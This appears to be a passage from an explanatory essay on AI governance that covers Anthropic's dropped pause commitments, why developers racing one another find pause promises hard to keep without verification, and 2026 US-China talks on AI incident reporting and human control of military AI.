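In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in some circumstances. Critics who called it "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The race between A and B shows why such promises are hard to keep. A developer that slows while its rival races gets the worst outcome in the table, and slowing may not make anyone safer. A promise to pause if the others do requires a much smaller sacrifice, but it achieves nothing until somebody can check what the others are doing.

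AI might help people negotiate and inspect, but it has to do so before it becomes dangerous. If it can improve governments ten years before then, they may be able to use it to prepare. If they have only a year or two, large institutions will probably change too slowly. A treaty that delays dangerous systems could therefore give people more time to benefit from safer ones.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its own account,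 China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

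None of this limits what either country may build, and the governments have announced no inspections or penalties. If each still thinks it would gain by racing alone, the talks haven't changed its incentive to race. But if both come to believe that a rushed superintelligence would probably be a disaster for the winner too, each will mainly need to know whether the other has stopped. A channel for reporting incidents could help them share evidence of the danger, but checking whether a rival has stopped would still require access to its data centres.
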